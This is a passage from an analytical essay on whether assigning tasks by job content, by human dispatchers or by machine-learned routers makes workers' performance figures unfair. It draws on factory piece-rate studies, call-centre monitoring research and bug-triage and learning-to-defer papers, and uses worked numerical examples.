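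Over a year of 200 jobs, most of this luck would even out, and nearly everyone would have between 43 and 57 percent gravy. Weekly comparisons are therefore much less fair than yearly ones. But this happens only if every operator can get every job. If one machine mostly gets badly timed parts, its operator can have poor figures for years, even if no one intended it.

### Waiting for parts, tools and inspectors

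Operators could have a bad day even on a gravy job, because they depended on other workers. Truckers brought the stock, tool crib attendants handed out tools and fixtures, and an inspector had to check the first piece. Allied employed few of these auxiliary workers, and at the start of a shift operators stood in line outside the crib and the inspector's office. The auxiliary workers earned a fixed daily wage, so they gained nothing by hurrying, and Burawoy and Lukacs describe considerable conflict between them and the operators.

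The operator who can drill fifteen pieces an hour needs almost seven and a half hours to make the 112 that count as 140 percent, which leaves him about half an hour to spare in an eight-hour shift. If he spends an hour in queues, he finishes 105, or 131 percent, and his record doesn't include the time he spent waiting.

This let personal favour affect an operator's figure a second time, after the job had been assigned. Chapoulie writes that in Roy's shop relations between operators and inspectors shifted between open hostility and something close to an alliance, and also varied from one individual to another. The different groups sometimes broke management's rules together to get more work done. A well-liked operator could presumably expect more of this help. A colleague with the same job and equal skill but fewer friends would then have had a lower figure.

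The figures mattered for more than pay. *Manufacturing Consent revisited* (Burawoy, 2012) describes the production quotas as creating a kind of game, which operators called "making out". A stinker could keep an operator out of the game for a whole shift. On a gravy job, he had to avoid exceeding the quota by too much, because a conspicuously high figure could lead to a tighter rate for everyone who later ran that job.

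### What the people on the shop floor knew

Operators and foremen had run these jobs or watched others run them, so they knew things the records left out and could tell a poor figure on a stinker from a poor figure on a gravy job. A foreman who saw 70 percent on a stinker could discount it. The engineers had the same figures but not the experience, so they could not tell which rates were loose.

This informal correction explains why such unequal jobs did not necessarily lead to unfair judgments. It also limits what the machine shop can show about routing by software. Equally able people could have very different figures because of the jobs they did, but whether anyone mistook this for a difference in ability depended on who read the figures and how well they knew the jobs.

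The Banki factory used this knowledge openly. Every year its engineers examined the output figures and guessed which rates were loosest. Department heads then discussed the proposed cuts with foremen, union officials and operators. From 1981 to 1984 the engineers proposed 2,338 cuts, and 1,347 were made. Burawoy and Lukacs believe these negotiations made Banki's rates fit the jobs better than Allied's did.

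However, the same negotiations favoured people with influence. Rates on jobs done by women and Roma tended to be tighter than those on more skilled men's jobs. A rejected cut might mean that the engineers had guessed wrong or that the operator had powerful friends, and the totals do not distinguish these cases. Burawoy and Lukacs also say their evidence comes from interviews and observation and is not "of a hard statistical character". Still, their evidence is a good reason not to treat what people on a shop floor know about their jobs as neutral.

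Workers in Roy's shop were also protected from unfair judgments because management could do little with a bad record. Labour was so short in 1944 that the company hardly ever dismissed anyone, and it merely transferred one man who wanted to be fired. Chapoulie cites a personnel manager from the period who complained that suspensions had lost their force too, because workers welcomed the break. Wages were frozen, and a worker who left without permission could have to wait sixty days before starting elsewhere. These conditions help explain why operators could hold back so openly. The same percentages might have frightened workers in a shop that dismissed its slowest tenth, and Chapoulie warns against applying Roy's detailed findings to other times and places.

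At Allied, the guaranteed wage protected operators from the immediate cost of a bad job, but they had to worry about layoffs as falling orders reduced production. Burawoy and Lukacs do not report that the company used percentages to choose whom to lay off.

### Assignment by people and assignment by software

Because people assigned the jobs, an operator could object before he started one. He could tell the scheduling man that he had already had two stinkers that week, and the scheduling man would know, without checking a record, whether the complaint was justified. He could also explain a low figure to a foreman who had seen the line outside the tool crib himself.

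An operator who was new, shy or unpopular had less chance of being heard, and he would have found it hard to prove that others got better jobs. A content-based router doesn't assign jobs by friendship. It can also keep a complete list of who got what, which would make an unfair task mix easier to find, but only if the list includes how difficult each task really was. A router that used Allied's official rates would have treated Monday's job and Tuesday's as equal, because both required ten pieces an hour. Replacing the scheduling man would have ended his favouritism, but it would also have removed the only person in the process who might have known that the rates were wrong.

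### Criticism of Burawoy's account

*Manufacturing Consent* tries to explain why operators worked as hard as they did when management could not simply force them to. Burawoy argues that they came to accept the rules of the game of making out by playing it. Dan Clawson and Richard Fantasia objected in *Beyond Burawoy* (1983) that he emphasised consent too much and conflict too little. The objection is serious for his theory but hardly affects what he found about rates, because a company can time a job badly whether its workers cooperate or fight.

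Whether he missed differences in who got the good jobs matters more here. Seniority and personal bargaining favour established workers, and what he later saw of women and Roma at Banki gives reason to ask whether something similar happened at Allied. In January 1945 women in American machinery plants averaged 81 cents an hour, a fifth less than men, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that they worked mainly in the less-skilled jobs. That average doesn't show how many women could have done the better-paid work if they had been given it.

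## Call centres where software deals out the calls

In call centres, a program called an automatic call distributor decides who talks to which customer, so workers have no scheduler to ask for something better, as a machine operator at Allied could after two bad jobs. The only information a basic distributor uses about workers is which kinds of calls they take and whether they are free. The same software usually times every call to the second, so call centres combine fairly pure content-based routing with unusually close measurement of individuals.

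### From the caller's menu to the next free worker

Suppose a customer phones her bank about a card payment she does not recognise. She chooses "cards" from a recorded menu, and the distributor puts her call in the cards queue. When someone on the cards team finishes a call, the distributor connects them to the customer who has waited longest. If several workers are free when a call arrives, it uses a rule to choose between them, such as picking whoever has been idle longest.

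The software also regulates the time between calls. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, analysed several thousand pages of documentation, mostly for software from Genesys, a leading vendor. Workers using it mark themselves as ready or not ready, and have to give a reason for not being ready, such as lunch or training. After a call they get a limited time to write their notes. Employers can show them a timer that turns yellow when half of this time has passed and red at 90 percent, and the supervisor may get an alert if a worker runs over. A call's handle time, a standard measure of how fast someone works, includes the conversation, any time on hold and the time spent on notes.

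This basic distributor passes the test of swapping two equally available and qualified workers, but predictive routing, which Genesys also sells, fails it. A manager chooses a goal, such as a lower average handle time, and a model then uses data on past calls to score every available worker for each new call. The call goes to the worker with the highest score, unless that would leave other workers idle for too long. An older Genesys module can feed skill ratings into the routing, including ratings for "friendliness" or for a worker's call metrics. Christl points out that this creates a feedback loop, because the ratings affect which calls workers get, and those calls affect later ratings.

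Both of these are routing by past behaviour, so they plainly judge workers. The basic distributor is the harder case.

### Pace and resistance

The best-known description of the work is the title of Taylor and Bain's *‘An assembly line in the head’* (1999). Unlike a car worker, who can see the next car coming, a call centre worker may see only a number on a screen, but she knows she will get another call as soon as she finishes this one. In a 2002 survey of 167 British call centres that Christl summarises, the median call lasted 3 minutes and 6 seconds, and workers answered an average of 73 calls a day.

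According to Christl, Taylor and Bain saw call centres as part of the spread of Taylorism, the division of work into timed, prescribed steps, from factories to offices. They stressed that it depended on human supervisors as well as automatic measurement. Targets made the work more monotonous and stressful, especially because workers also had to speak in an approved way. Woodcock (2015) developed the idea in an ethnography of a call centre, drawing partly on Burawoy's methods.

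In *Edwards revisited*, Callaghan and Thompson (2001) studied a British call centre they call Telebank. They interviewed managers and customer service staff, and observed recruitment, training and the work itself. The software that distributed calls was a clear case of what Edwards calls technical control, but Telebank combined it with bureaucratic control, and the two were harder to separate than Edwards had suggested. Callaghan and Thompson argue that management combined them partly to camouflage control. Workers are more likely to argue with a supervisor who hands them each call than with a queue, which makes the pace look like a property of the system.

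The camouflage was not perfect, and workers and managers at Telebank still clashed. Other researchers had compared call centres to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. *Entrapped by the ‘electronic panopticon’?* (Bain and Taylor, 2000) thoroughly criticises this comparison. Bain and Taylor accepted that employers could measure call centre workers to an unprecedented degree, but objected that the comparison made workers look powerless when they could still organise and resist.

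Some resistance was individual. Callaghan and Thompson found that workers often coped with stress by quitting, as Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) recount in *Making call center jobs better*. Quitting costs the employer money but does little for the people who stay. Call centre workers also have a harder time protecting themselves than the operators at Allied did, because they can't save up finished calls for a bad day as the operators could with finished pieces.

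### How managers use the records

Genesys software gives supervisors lists of named workers with their login times, breaks, average handle times and numbers of calls. Anyone with access can turn these lists into rankings by sorting them. Another report lists workers who put customers on hold for too long, spend too long on their notes or have unusually short conversations. Managers can also give each worker a numerical rank and let those with higher ranks choose their shifts first, which Genesys recommends as a reward for high performers.

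Christl is careful to say that documentation shows what employers can do with the software, and not what they actually do. Fieldwork fills part of the gap. In 2002 Peter Bain and colleagues described four British call centres, all of which made heavy use of targets. Christl reports some of them:

- an average handle time below 5.5 minutes
- notes taking up less than 4 percent of handle time
- idle time, including trips to the toilet, below 10 percent of the shift

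Supervisors intervened whenever a call lasted more than ten minutes. One centre sorted workers into those who had missed, met or exceeded their targets, and set their annual bonuses accordingly. Workers who missed targets faced coaching sessions or dismissal.

In an Italian survey of 1,715 workers in 19 call centres, about 85 percent said that missing the company's targets had consequences. Two thirds mentioned verbal warnings, 49 percent lower bonuses or other financial losses, 37 percent the loss of the job, and 35 percent penalties in the allocation of tasks. If these workers were right, some of the employers used task assignments as a punishment, regardless of what data their call-distribution software used.

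Doellgast and O'Brady surveyed American call centre workers in 2017 through their union, the Communications Workers of America. They received about 2,200 usable responses and matched 2,100 of them to employers. About 70 percent of respondents felt that their employer used monitoring data mainly to discipline them, while around 30 percent agreed that it helped to develop their skills. More than 70 percent considered their performance metrics unreasonable, and about half thought layoffs for poor performance were likely. Respondents viewed their supervisors more favourably than the system, with 68 percent saying that their supervisor treated them with respect.

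Respondents were only about 5 percent of the workers the union represented at these employers, and unhappy workers may have been more willing to respond, so the percentages may be too high. The differences between employers are more informative. At the two companies with the least stress, about a third of respondents reported very high stress, compared with over 60 percent at most of the others. The less stressful employers trained workers more and used monitoring less for punishment. All the employers presumably had some kind of call distributor, which suggests that much of the discipline came from how managers used the data.

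This fits the same two researchers' follow-up study, *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021), which used a survey of 1,894 workers, interviews and focus groups. They found that unions could reduce emotional exhaustion by getting employers to monitor fairly and use monitoring for training. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady found that worker representatives at telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway had also protected workers' privacy and discretion, though by different legal routes.

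The effect of newer software that uses AI to assess calls also depends on how employers use it. According to Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, some employers used the assessments only for coaching, so workers could ignore advice that didn't suit the situation. Others used them directly in performance evaluations, which often left out the context. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call centre workers in Britain and Greece. These workers were worried about the new technology but tended to trace the problem to the company's culture and business model.

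The lost context often includes things the worker cannot control. In another study that Christl reviews, German workers complained that their bonuses depended on faulty products, policy changes and understaffing.

### When AI answers the easy calls

When a company has an AI system answer simple requests, its workers get a larger share of hard calls, so their average handle time rises even if nobody works more slowly. For example, if 70 of 100 calls are easy and last 4 minutes each, and 30 are hard and last 12, the calls take 280 + 360 = 640 minutes, an average of 6.4 minutes. If AI takes 56 of the easy calls, the workers get the other 14 and all 30 hard ones, which take 56 + 360 = 416 minutes. The average over these 44 calls is about 9.5 minutes, almost 50% higher.

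With these call lengths, the average call lasts 4 + 8*p* minutes, where *p* is the share of hard calls. AI has raised that share from 30 percent to 68 percent. In the call centres that Bain and colleagues studied, a supervisor would have stepped in on 30 percent of calls before the change and 68 percent after it.

The company could also cut too many jobs. AI has taken 56 percent of the calls but only 35 percent of the work, because the calls it took were short. If the company cut its staff by 56 percent, each remaining worker would have almost 50 percent more work, nearly all of it hard calls.

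Canadian research supports the assumption that AI leaves workers with the hard calls. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady of McMaster University says that AI can handle simple matters, so workers get mostly complicated calls from angry customers. Companies also make it harder to reach a person, and workers have to keep telling frustrated customers to use the automated systems. *AI at Work*, from the Canadian union Unifor, describes a panel where participants likewise said that partial automation left workers with the most complex and emotionally demanding contacts. Neither source gives figures for how the mix of calls has changed.

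Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports on a survey of 168 South Korean call centre workers that the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions carried out from September to November 2025. The average number of complaints a day rose from 8.55 to 10.08 after AI was introduced, an increase of 18 percent. About 63 percent of the workers had dealt with complaints caused by the AI systems, and 61 percent said their working conditions had worsened. Only 1.5 percent reported any consultation between management and labour about introducing AI.

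The survey was small, and a union federation ran it. Its figure for complaints before AI presumably comes from workers' memories. More complaints do not necessarily mean more hard calls, since some customers were complaining about the AI itself. Still, if customers reach a worker only after a chatbot has failed them, even an easy call may start with an argument and take longer than the 4 minutes used in the arithmetic.

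An AI system that collects the customer's details first could also have the opposite effect and shorten the hard calls. Measuring handle times before and after would show the size of the overall effect, but nobody seems to have published such a measurement from 2025 or 2026 for a call centre where AI took over the easy calls. Handle time might also miss some of the work. The headline of Lee's article quotes a complaint about spending an extra hour after each shift on paperwork from calls, which a log that stops at the end of the shift would not include.

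Collective bargaining can limit what employers do with the longer averages. *Contested Automation* (2026) examines how unions fight the harmful effects of AI and algorithms on call centre jobs. O'Brady says that some managers are not allowed to use performance data to discipline workers, and that one union agreement bans keyword searches for tracking calls. Such limits matter because an employer that wants to dismiss someone can now search AI-made transcripts of all her calls and list every mistake. Even the best workers make mistakes, and one who gets mostly hard calls probably makes more. In cases that O'Brady's team examined in Germany and Italy, employers could monitor only teams, not individuals. This prevents employers from ranking individuals, but a team that handles disputes can still look slow next to one that handles address changes.

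### How the faster worker can come last

The same arithmetic can reverse a ranking. If worker A is faster than worker B on both easy and hard calls but gets far more of the hard ones, A's average call time can still be longer than B's.

| Worker | Easy call (minutes) | Hard call (minutes) | Share of hard calls | Average handle time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 11 | 80% | 9.5 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 20% | 5.6 |

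A's average is 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 11 = 9.5 minutes, and B's is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6. By average handle time, A looks 70 percent slower than B. If they swapped call mixes, A would average 5 minutes and B 10.4. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

A smaller difference in task mix is enough to cancel out A's greater speed. If B still gets 20 percent hard calls, A falls behind once more than 28 percent of hers are hard. A manager might not notice a difference of eight percentage points.

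A basic distributor can produce these mixes without using information about how good A and B are. A might be on the disputes team and B on the balance enquiries team. They might take the same categories on different shifts, with more hard calls in the evening. Or the company might introduce AI for balance enquiries first, which would change B's work but not A's.

A supervisor may also have put A on the disputes team because she is good at disputes. In that case, the supervisor's good opinion of her led to the longer handle times that make her look worse. If the company pays bonuses for a low average handle time, A could raise her pay by getting moved to easier calls.

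### Assigning calls at random

Workers can still be compared fairly if the distributor assigns calls at random. Everyone can then expect the same mix of calls, so a lasting difference in handle time must come from something other than the calls.

In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied the call centre of a large financial firm in Western Europe, which assigned incoming calls to workers at random. From February to December 2023, 147 workers handled 187,839 calls, averaging about eight and a half minutes each. The firm treated average handle time as its most important indicator, and its training aimed to bring it below ten minutes.

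The study tested an AI tool that analysed all of the workers' calls for their trainers. Trainers had previously picked three calls per worker to discuss, and those calls were often unrepresentative. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the tool reduced handle time by about 60 seconds, or 9 percent, with reductions of 17 percent for newer workers and 7 percent for more experienced ones. Random assignment made the result more credible, because the workers whose trainers got the tool could not have become faster just by getting easier calls.

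This evidence is about using AI for training, which lowers the average call time, whereas automating easy calls raises it. In the earlier example, automation raised the average from 6.4 to 9.5 minutes. If training cut that by 9 percent, a company that introduced both at once might see its average rise from 6.4 to 8.6 minutes and could easily conclude that the training had failed.

Random assignment also needs enough calls to rank workers reliably. If 30 percent of calls are hard, A's true average is 5.75 minutes and B's is 6.4, a difference of 39 seconds. With 20 calls each in a day, chance differences in the mix of calls alone typically move a worker's average by about 49 seconds, so a daily ranking often puts B ahead of A. With 200 calls, roughly what the workers in the European firm handled in a month, the effect of chance falls to about 16 seconds, and a monthly ranking would usually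 put A first.

The main requirement is that every worker can handle every call. The European firm gave new workers a four-week course and then individual training every two weeks on average. Most of the jobs required a vocational or bachelor's degree. A company that employs specialists for fraud or bereavement would have to train all its workers in these subjects or accept worse service. The distributor can choose only among people who are at work, so evening-shift workers still get evening calls.

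Perfect random assignment would make it fair to compare workers with each other, but not with an old target. If AI takes the easy calls, all workers may get the same harder mix and miss a target of 6.4 minutes. A fair comparison of speed also does not show why workers differ. Newer workers at the European firm spent more time looking things up or asking colleagues, which is a reason to train them and not necessarily to dismiss them.

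### Adjusting for difficulty

A company that wants to keep its specialists can adjust the figures after the calls. It works out how long a worker's calls would normally have taken and compares this with how long they did take. Suppose an easy call normally takes 4 minutes and a hard one 12. A's mix should then average 10.4 minutes. She averages 9.5, which is 9 percent less than expected, while B averages exactly the expected 5.6, so A ranks first again. Some hotels do something similar by giving more credits for a difficult room than for an easy one.

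For this to work, the company has to record the type of every call, and the label should not come from the worker whose speed is being judged. In Genesys software, workers may have to choose a code for the outcome of a call from a list. If they were allowed 12 minutes for a dispute and 4 for a balance enquiry, they would have a reason to record balance enquiries as disputes. The AI tool at the European firm avoided this problem by identifying the topic of each call from its transcript.

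The adjustment also works only if different workers handle the same types of calls. If A takes nearly all the hard calls, the company's average for hard calls will be close to her own 11 minutes. Her expected average then falls to 9.6, and her lead almost disappears because the company is comparing her mostly with herself. Giving B some of the hard calls would solve this, so a good adjustment may also need a little random assignment.

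ICMI, which trains and advises contact centre managers, has described a call centre that adjusted its scores by call type. Each call starts with 80 points. A worker can earn up to 20 more by finishing it in less than 85 percent of the average time for its type, and loses 20 for transferring it. Scoring by type is fairer to A than using a raw average, but at her usual speed she would still earn no bonus. She takes 3.5 minutes on easy calls and 11 on hard ones, which is faster than average for both types, but the bonus requires times under 3.4 and 10.2 minutes.

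The penalty for transfers reduced the median transfer rate in the queue for online banking access from 13.6 to 8.9 percent within six months. This is an improvement if workers had been passing on calls they could have solved, but not if customers now stay with someone who cannot help them. The experiments in *The Gatekeeper’s Dilemma* give some reason to worry about this. When transfers cost participants money, they transferred too few customers, even after the researchers accounted for the penalty making transfers less worthwhile.

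### When workers reroute calls themselves

Workers who transfer calls are correcting the distributor, and they are sometimes right to do so. Schecter, Wowak and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioral perspective on service center routing*, studied this at a North American technology company with more than 180 service workers. They used data on 79,994 calls, conducted interviews and visited the centre. In an example from Roddel's *Humans vs. automation*, the company's routing rules might tell worker A to pass a problem to worker B, perhaps because B has a shorter queue, but A sends it to worker C, as she always has.

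The researchers call this habit behavioural inertia. It generally took more time and money than following the rules, but it helped when the worker who passed on the call was an expert or the problem was especially hard. They recommend giving workers some discretion, but not too much. Under the penalty at ICMI's call centre, an expert with a very difficult call loses as many points as a beginner with a simple one.

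Nicholas Berente, one of the researchers, argued in The Observer's *Notre Dame researchers study behavioral inertia in customer service call centers* (2021) that people do better on hard calls because they quickly get a feel for how complex a problem is and how much a colleague knows, both of which are difficult for computers to measure. A language model can now estimate the difficulty of a call from its transcript far better than software could in 2021. But it still has little evidence of what C knows if nobody has recorded that C once solved a similar problem. Berente's colleague Kaitlin Wowak similarly said that workers may know things about each other that a company cannot put into routing rules.

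Statistical adjustment is also difficult because complexity is hard to measure. A category such as "cards" covers both a forgotten PIN and a fraud that has emptied three accounts. If colleagues keep transferring the fraud calls to C, her work is much harder than anyone else's, even if the distributor assigned the original calls at random. Her adjusted score will still be too low if the log labels both kinds of call "cards". To treat her fairly, the company would have to record who transferred each call and why, or ask the colleagues who transfer them to her.

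## Support-ticket software that learns from past assignments

When call centre workers keep transferring the worst fraud calls to one colleague, a router can learn to send her such calls even if nobody has recorded that she is good at them. The company would train the router on transcripts of old calls, each paired with the name of whoever finally solved the problem, and the router would then send calls about emptied accounts to her. It would look content-based because its only input would be the text of the new call, but it would contain an estimate of her ability.

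In the argument for separation, a router is *a* = *f*(*t*), where *t* is the task's properties. A trained router is closer to *a* = *f*(*t*; *θ*), where *θ* is what the model learned from old tickets and the people who handled them. A worker's skill is not an input, so a change in it today would not change who gets a new ticket. But her skill last year affected the old records, which determined *θ*.

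### From old reports to a list of names

Most public research on such routers concerns bug reports, because open-source software projects publish the reports and the names of the developers who fixed the bugs. *DeepTriage* (Mani, Sankaran and Aralikatte, 2018) gives an example from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. A report complained that a build tool loaded the same file several times, and the record shows which developer fixed the problem. From many such pairs of report text and developer name, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories) learns which descriptions tend to go with which developer. For a new report, it gives every developer a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

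Mani and colleagues collected about 860,000 bug reports from Chromium and two parts of the Mozilla project. About 271,000 of them had both a fix and a named developer, so the researchers used the rest to teach their model the language of bug reports. In 34 to 47 percent of cases, the developer who had fixed the bug was among the ten the model ranked most likely.

Microsoft built a different system, also called DeepTriage, for failures in its Azure cloud service. It learned from past incidents, each labeled with the first team to get it under control, and recommended five teams for each new incident (Pham, Jain and colleagues, *DeepTriage*, 2020). Its F1 score, which falls if a system recommends wrong teams or misses the right one, was 82.9 percent. Azure had used it since October 2017.

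Newer systems use language models. Kiashemshaki, Khosravani and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained a small model on bug reports from Mozilla and from Eclipse, a set of programming tools. The model's first choice was right for 15.6 percent of the Eclipse reports and 1.3 percent of the Mozilla reports. Its list of ten names included the right developer for 47.5 percent of Eclipse reports and 75.3 percent of Mozilla reports. Picking at random from the Mozilla lists would have been right about 7.5 percent of the time, so the 1.3 percent probably reflects a problem with how the model produced single names. Even a shortlist can affect who gets work, because a busy dispatcher may not look beyond it.

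### Copying the dispatcher

Some of these routers learn to copy past dispatchers. In *TianoForge*, Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026) built one for an open-source firmware project, where bug reports had waited an average of almost 11 days for their first assignee. The prompt contains the new report, 36 other reports with their assignees, and some rules, such as sending certain build errors in the cryptography code to a particular developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the same first assignee as the project had for 36 of the 37 reports (97.3 percent). This task was easier than the one at Mozilla because the model could choose only among developers assigned to those 37 reports.

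The 97.3 percent measures agreement with earlier assignments, not how well the developers did the work. The first assignee may not have fixed the bug, since Kiashemshaki and colleagues note that the developer listed on a report is often not the one who resolved it.

A router that imitates past assignments can also copy a dispatcher's favouritism. If the scheduling man at Allied had kept records, a router trained on them might have learned to give gravy jobs to his friends, even without information about who his friends were, as long as the job descriptions showed which jobs were gravy.

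A router that imitates past assignments can exaggerate their patterns. Suppose a dispatcher gave one worker 60 of 100 billing tickets and a colleague 40, only because the first works longer hours. A router that learns from those assignments and always picks the most likely worker will give the first worker every new billing ticket.

### Predicting who will succeed

Other routers try to predict who would do the task well. For a ticket *x*, such a router chooses

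*r*(*x*) = argmax over workers *j* of *p*ⱼ(*x*),

where *p*ⱼ(*x*) is the estimated chance that worker *j* resolves the ticket. "Argmax" means the worker for whom this chance is highest. If a customer writes that a shop charged her twice, and the estimates are 90 percent for Ana and 60 percent for Ben, Ana gets the ticket.

This *p*ⱼ is an estimate of performance. A supervisor who wrote that Ana resolves nine in ten billing tickets and Ben only six would be evaluating them, and the router uses the same figures. Even if the model stores no overall score for anyone, a person with access to it could rank the workers by running a thousand typical tickets through it and averaging each worker's estimates.

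What a router learns about Ana and Ben depends on what its developers train it to predict. Suppose a dispatcher gave each of them 50 billing tickets, of which Ana resolved 45 and Ben 30. Three routers could learn different things from this history:

| What the router predicts | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the dispatcher would choose | 50% | 50% |
| Whose name is on a resolved ticket | 60% | 40% |
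| Whether this worker would resolve the ticket | 90% | 60% |

The middle row corresponds to a router trained only on solved tickets, like the one Mani and colleagues built. Ana accounted for 45 of the 75 solved tickets, or 60 percent. That share depends on how many tickets each person received as well as on ability. If Ana had received 100 tickets and Ben 200, at the same success rates, they would have solved 90 and 120, and the router would have ranked Ben higher. Only the last row estimates performance separately from workload, and the company can calculate it only if it records failures as well as successes.

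### Learning to defer

A field of research called learning to defer makes such estimates explicitly. It trains a system to choose, for each case, whether to let a model decide or pass the case to a person, and which person if several are available. The system uses the same argmax with the model as an extra candidate, so the model keeps a case if it is more likely to be right than any of the people.

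*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applied this to fraud analysts who accept or reject bank account applications. The system's human expertise model takes the details of an application and an analyst's ID number, and estimates the chance that this analyst would decide correctly. The system can calculate this for every analyst on each new application, so it compares all of them even though the application contains nothing about them.

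Under the basic rule, an analyst who was better than everybody else at everything would get every case, which Alves and colleagues say is not feasible. They therefore limit how many cases each analyst can take in a batch. A solver then looks for the best set of assignments for the whole batch, allowing for the different costs of missing a fraud and rejecting an honest customer. In tests with teams of nine analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent. The analysts were simulated, so the tests do not show how real ones would react.

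*FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for the same kind of research, lets researchers vary the analysts' capacity and absences, and choose whether the team includes "unfair" analysts, which presumably means unfair to applicants. A system could treat all applicants alike and still be unfair to the analysts, for example by giving one analyst nearly all the cases from which she could learn something new.

### Why Ben's estimate stays at 60 percent

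Suppose the support office installs the success-predicting router, and it sends every later billing ticket to Ana because her success rate is 90 percent and Ben's is 60. The router then gets no new evidence about Ben's billing work. He might take a course and become able to resolve 95 percent of billing tickets, but his record would still be 30 out of 50, and he would still get none.

The router can correct an overestimate of Ben's ability but not an underestimate. If it had overrated him, it would have sent him tickets, and his failures would have lowered the estimate. Because it underrates him, it doesn't send him the tickets that could raise the estimate.

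Ben's 60 percent may also have been misleading from the start. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap when each handled 50 tickets, but the mix of easy and hard tickets could explain all of it. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good, and both resolve every easy billing ticket and half of the hard ones. If Ana got 40 easy tickets and 10 hard ones, and Ben got 10 easy and 40 hard, she resolved 45 (90 percent) and he resolved 30 (60 percent).

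If the model could identify hard tickets from their text, it would rate Ana and Ben equally on both hard and easy tickets. But customers often leave out what makes a problem hard, and the model then attributes the difference in success rates to Ben. Sending all the tickets to Ana would not reveal the mistake, because if half of them are hard, her success rate falls to 75 percent, still higher than Ben's 60.

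Limiting Ana's workload does not necessarily help. Suppose the office gets 50 billing tickets and 50 login problems a day, and Ana and Ben can each take 50 tickets. For login problems, the estimates are 95 percent for Ana and 90 percent for Ben. If Ana does billing and Ben does logins, they should resolve 45 + 45 = 90 tickets. If they swap, they should resolve 47.5 + 30 = 77.5. The solver therefore gives Ben a full day of login problems, and he still gets no chance to show that he has improved at billing.

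Newcomers have no record. Kiashemshaki and colleagues removed developers with fewer than ten resolved bugs from their data, so their router could choose only developers who had resolved at least ten. Mani and colleagues found that accuracy for Chromium rose from 37.9 percent with no minimum number of past fixes per developer to 42.7 percent with a minimum of 20. Researchers who want to report high accuracy therefore have a reason to leave out the people with the shortest records. A company using such a router would have to assign newcomers their first tickets some other way.

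### What random tickets cost

The usual fix is to assign a few tickets at random. Suppose the router picks randomly between Ana and Ben for one billing ticket in ten and sends the rest to Ana. Out of 1,000 tickets, about 50 then go to Ben. If the estimates of 90 percent for Ana and 60 percent for Ben are right, the office resolves 50 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 15 fewer tickets, or 885 instead of 900. Those 15 customers have to write again or wait for someone else.

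If Ben can now resolve 95 percent, he will resolve 47 or 48 of his 50 new tickets. But if the router adds these to his old record, his total will be about 78 out of 100, still well below Ana's 90 percent. He would need 300 new tickets to catch up with her, which at this rate would take 6,000 billing tickets. Random assignment therefore works much faster if the router also gives less weight to old results. On his 50 new tickets alone, Ben would be ahead of Ana, although a lead of five points on so few tickets could be luck.

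The gains from testing can outweigh the losses. If Ben's true resolution rate for billing tickets is 95 percent and Ana's is 90, sending those tickets to Ben would resolve about 50 more per thousand. A company could also limit the harm by testing only on tickets where a delay matters little, but then it would not learn how Ben handles urgent ones.

In the simulation by Alves and colleagues, the system had a good start because every alert went to a randomly chosen analyst for four months, which produced about 2,900 decisions per analyst on a similar mix of cases. A real bank that did this would knowingly give some cases to analysts who were more likely to get them wrong. The benefit is also temporary, because if the bank later retrains the system on the system's own assignments, it may again have no recent evidence about some analysts.

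### Routers that choose only a team

A router that chooses a team avoids most of these problems. *TeleDoCTR* (2026) describes troubleshooting software for telecommunications in which a language model reads a ticket and generates the name of the responsible team. If Ana and Ben are both on the billing team, the model's answer is "billing" regardless of which of them handles the ticket. The model is trained only on pairs of tickets and teams, so it cannot learn whether Ana or Ben is the better worker.

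Someone still has to choose a person within the team. Azure uses an on-call roster for urgent incidents, so the choice depends on who is on duty. If a supervisor or a second router chose by past success instead, Ben's assignments would again depend on his record.

Routing to a team can also work without much information about past behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 90.7 percent of the incidents detected by monitoring software reached the right team at the first attempt. The titles of these tickets can name the service that caused the incident, which makes the right team fairly obvious. Of the incidents that people detected, 14.3 percent needed reassignment.

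Team labels can be misleading too. Pham and colleagues found that some Azure teams handled incidents they weren't responsible for, so the router learned to recommend the wrong teams. Microsoft added a field where engineers could enter the responsible team. Without such a correction, a team that often helps other teams could be assigned more of those teams' work. Except on a one-person team, that would be a workload problem for the whole team rather than a judgment of any member.

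### Spreading code reviews

Code review, in which engineers check a colleague's change before it becomes part of the company's software, provides evidence about people whom a recommender had passed over. Many companies use software that suggests reviewers, often people who have reviewed or edited the same files before. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2023) found in *Systemic Gender Inequities in Who Reviews Code* that among full-time software engineers at Google in 2019, the median woman completed 162 reviews and the median man 215. The gap was 16.8 percent after adjustment for factors such as role, seniority and team.

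Two of the signals Google's reviewer recommender used were correlated with gender. The first was past reviews. Engineers tended to choose men when they picked reviewers themselves, and the recommender repeated and amplified these choices. The second was the number of changes a person had written. Women wrote fewer changes in the same time, but theirs contained more lines of code, so the count put them at a disadvantage.

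Google then changed the recommender, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that giving less weight to past reviews distributes reviews more equally. They measured the effect on large-scale changes, which touch many parts of the code. The share of women who received such changes to review rose from 35 to 43 percent, and the share of men from 48 to 53 percent, so the gap narrowed but did not close. After adjustment, the increase was 7.4 percentage points for women and 5.3 for men.

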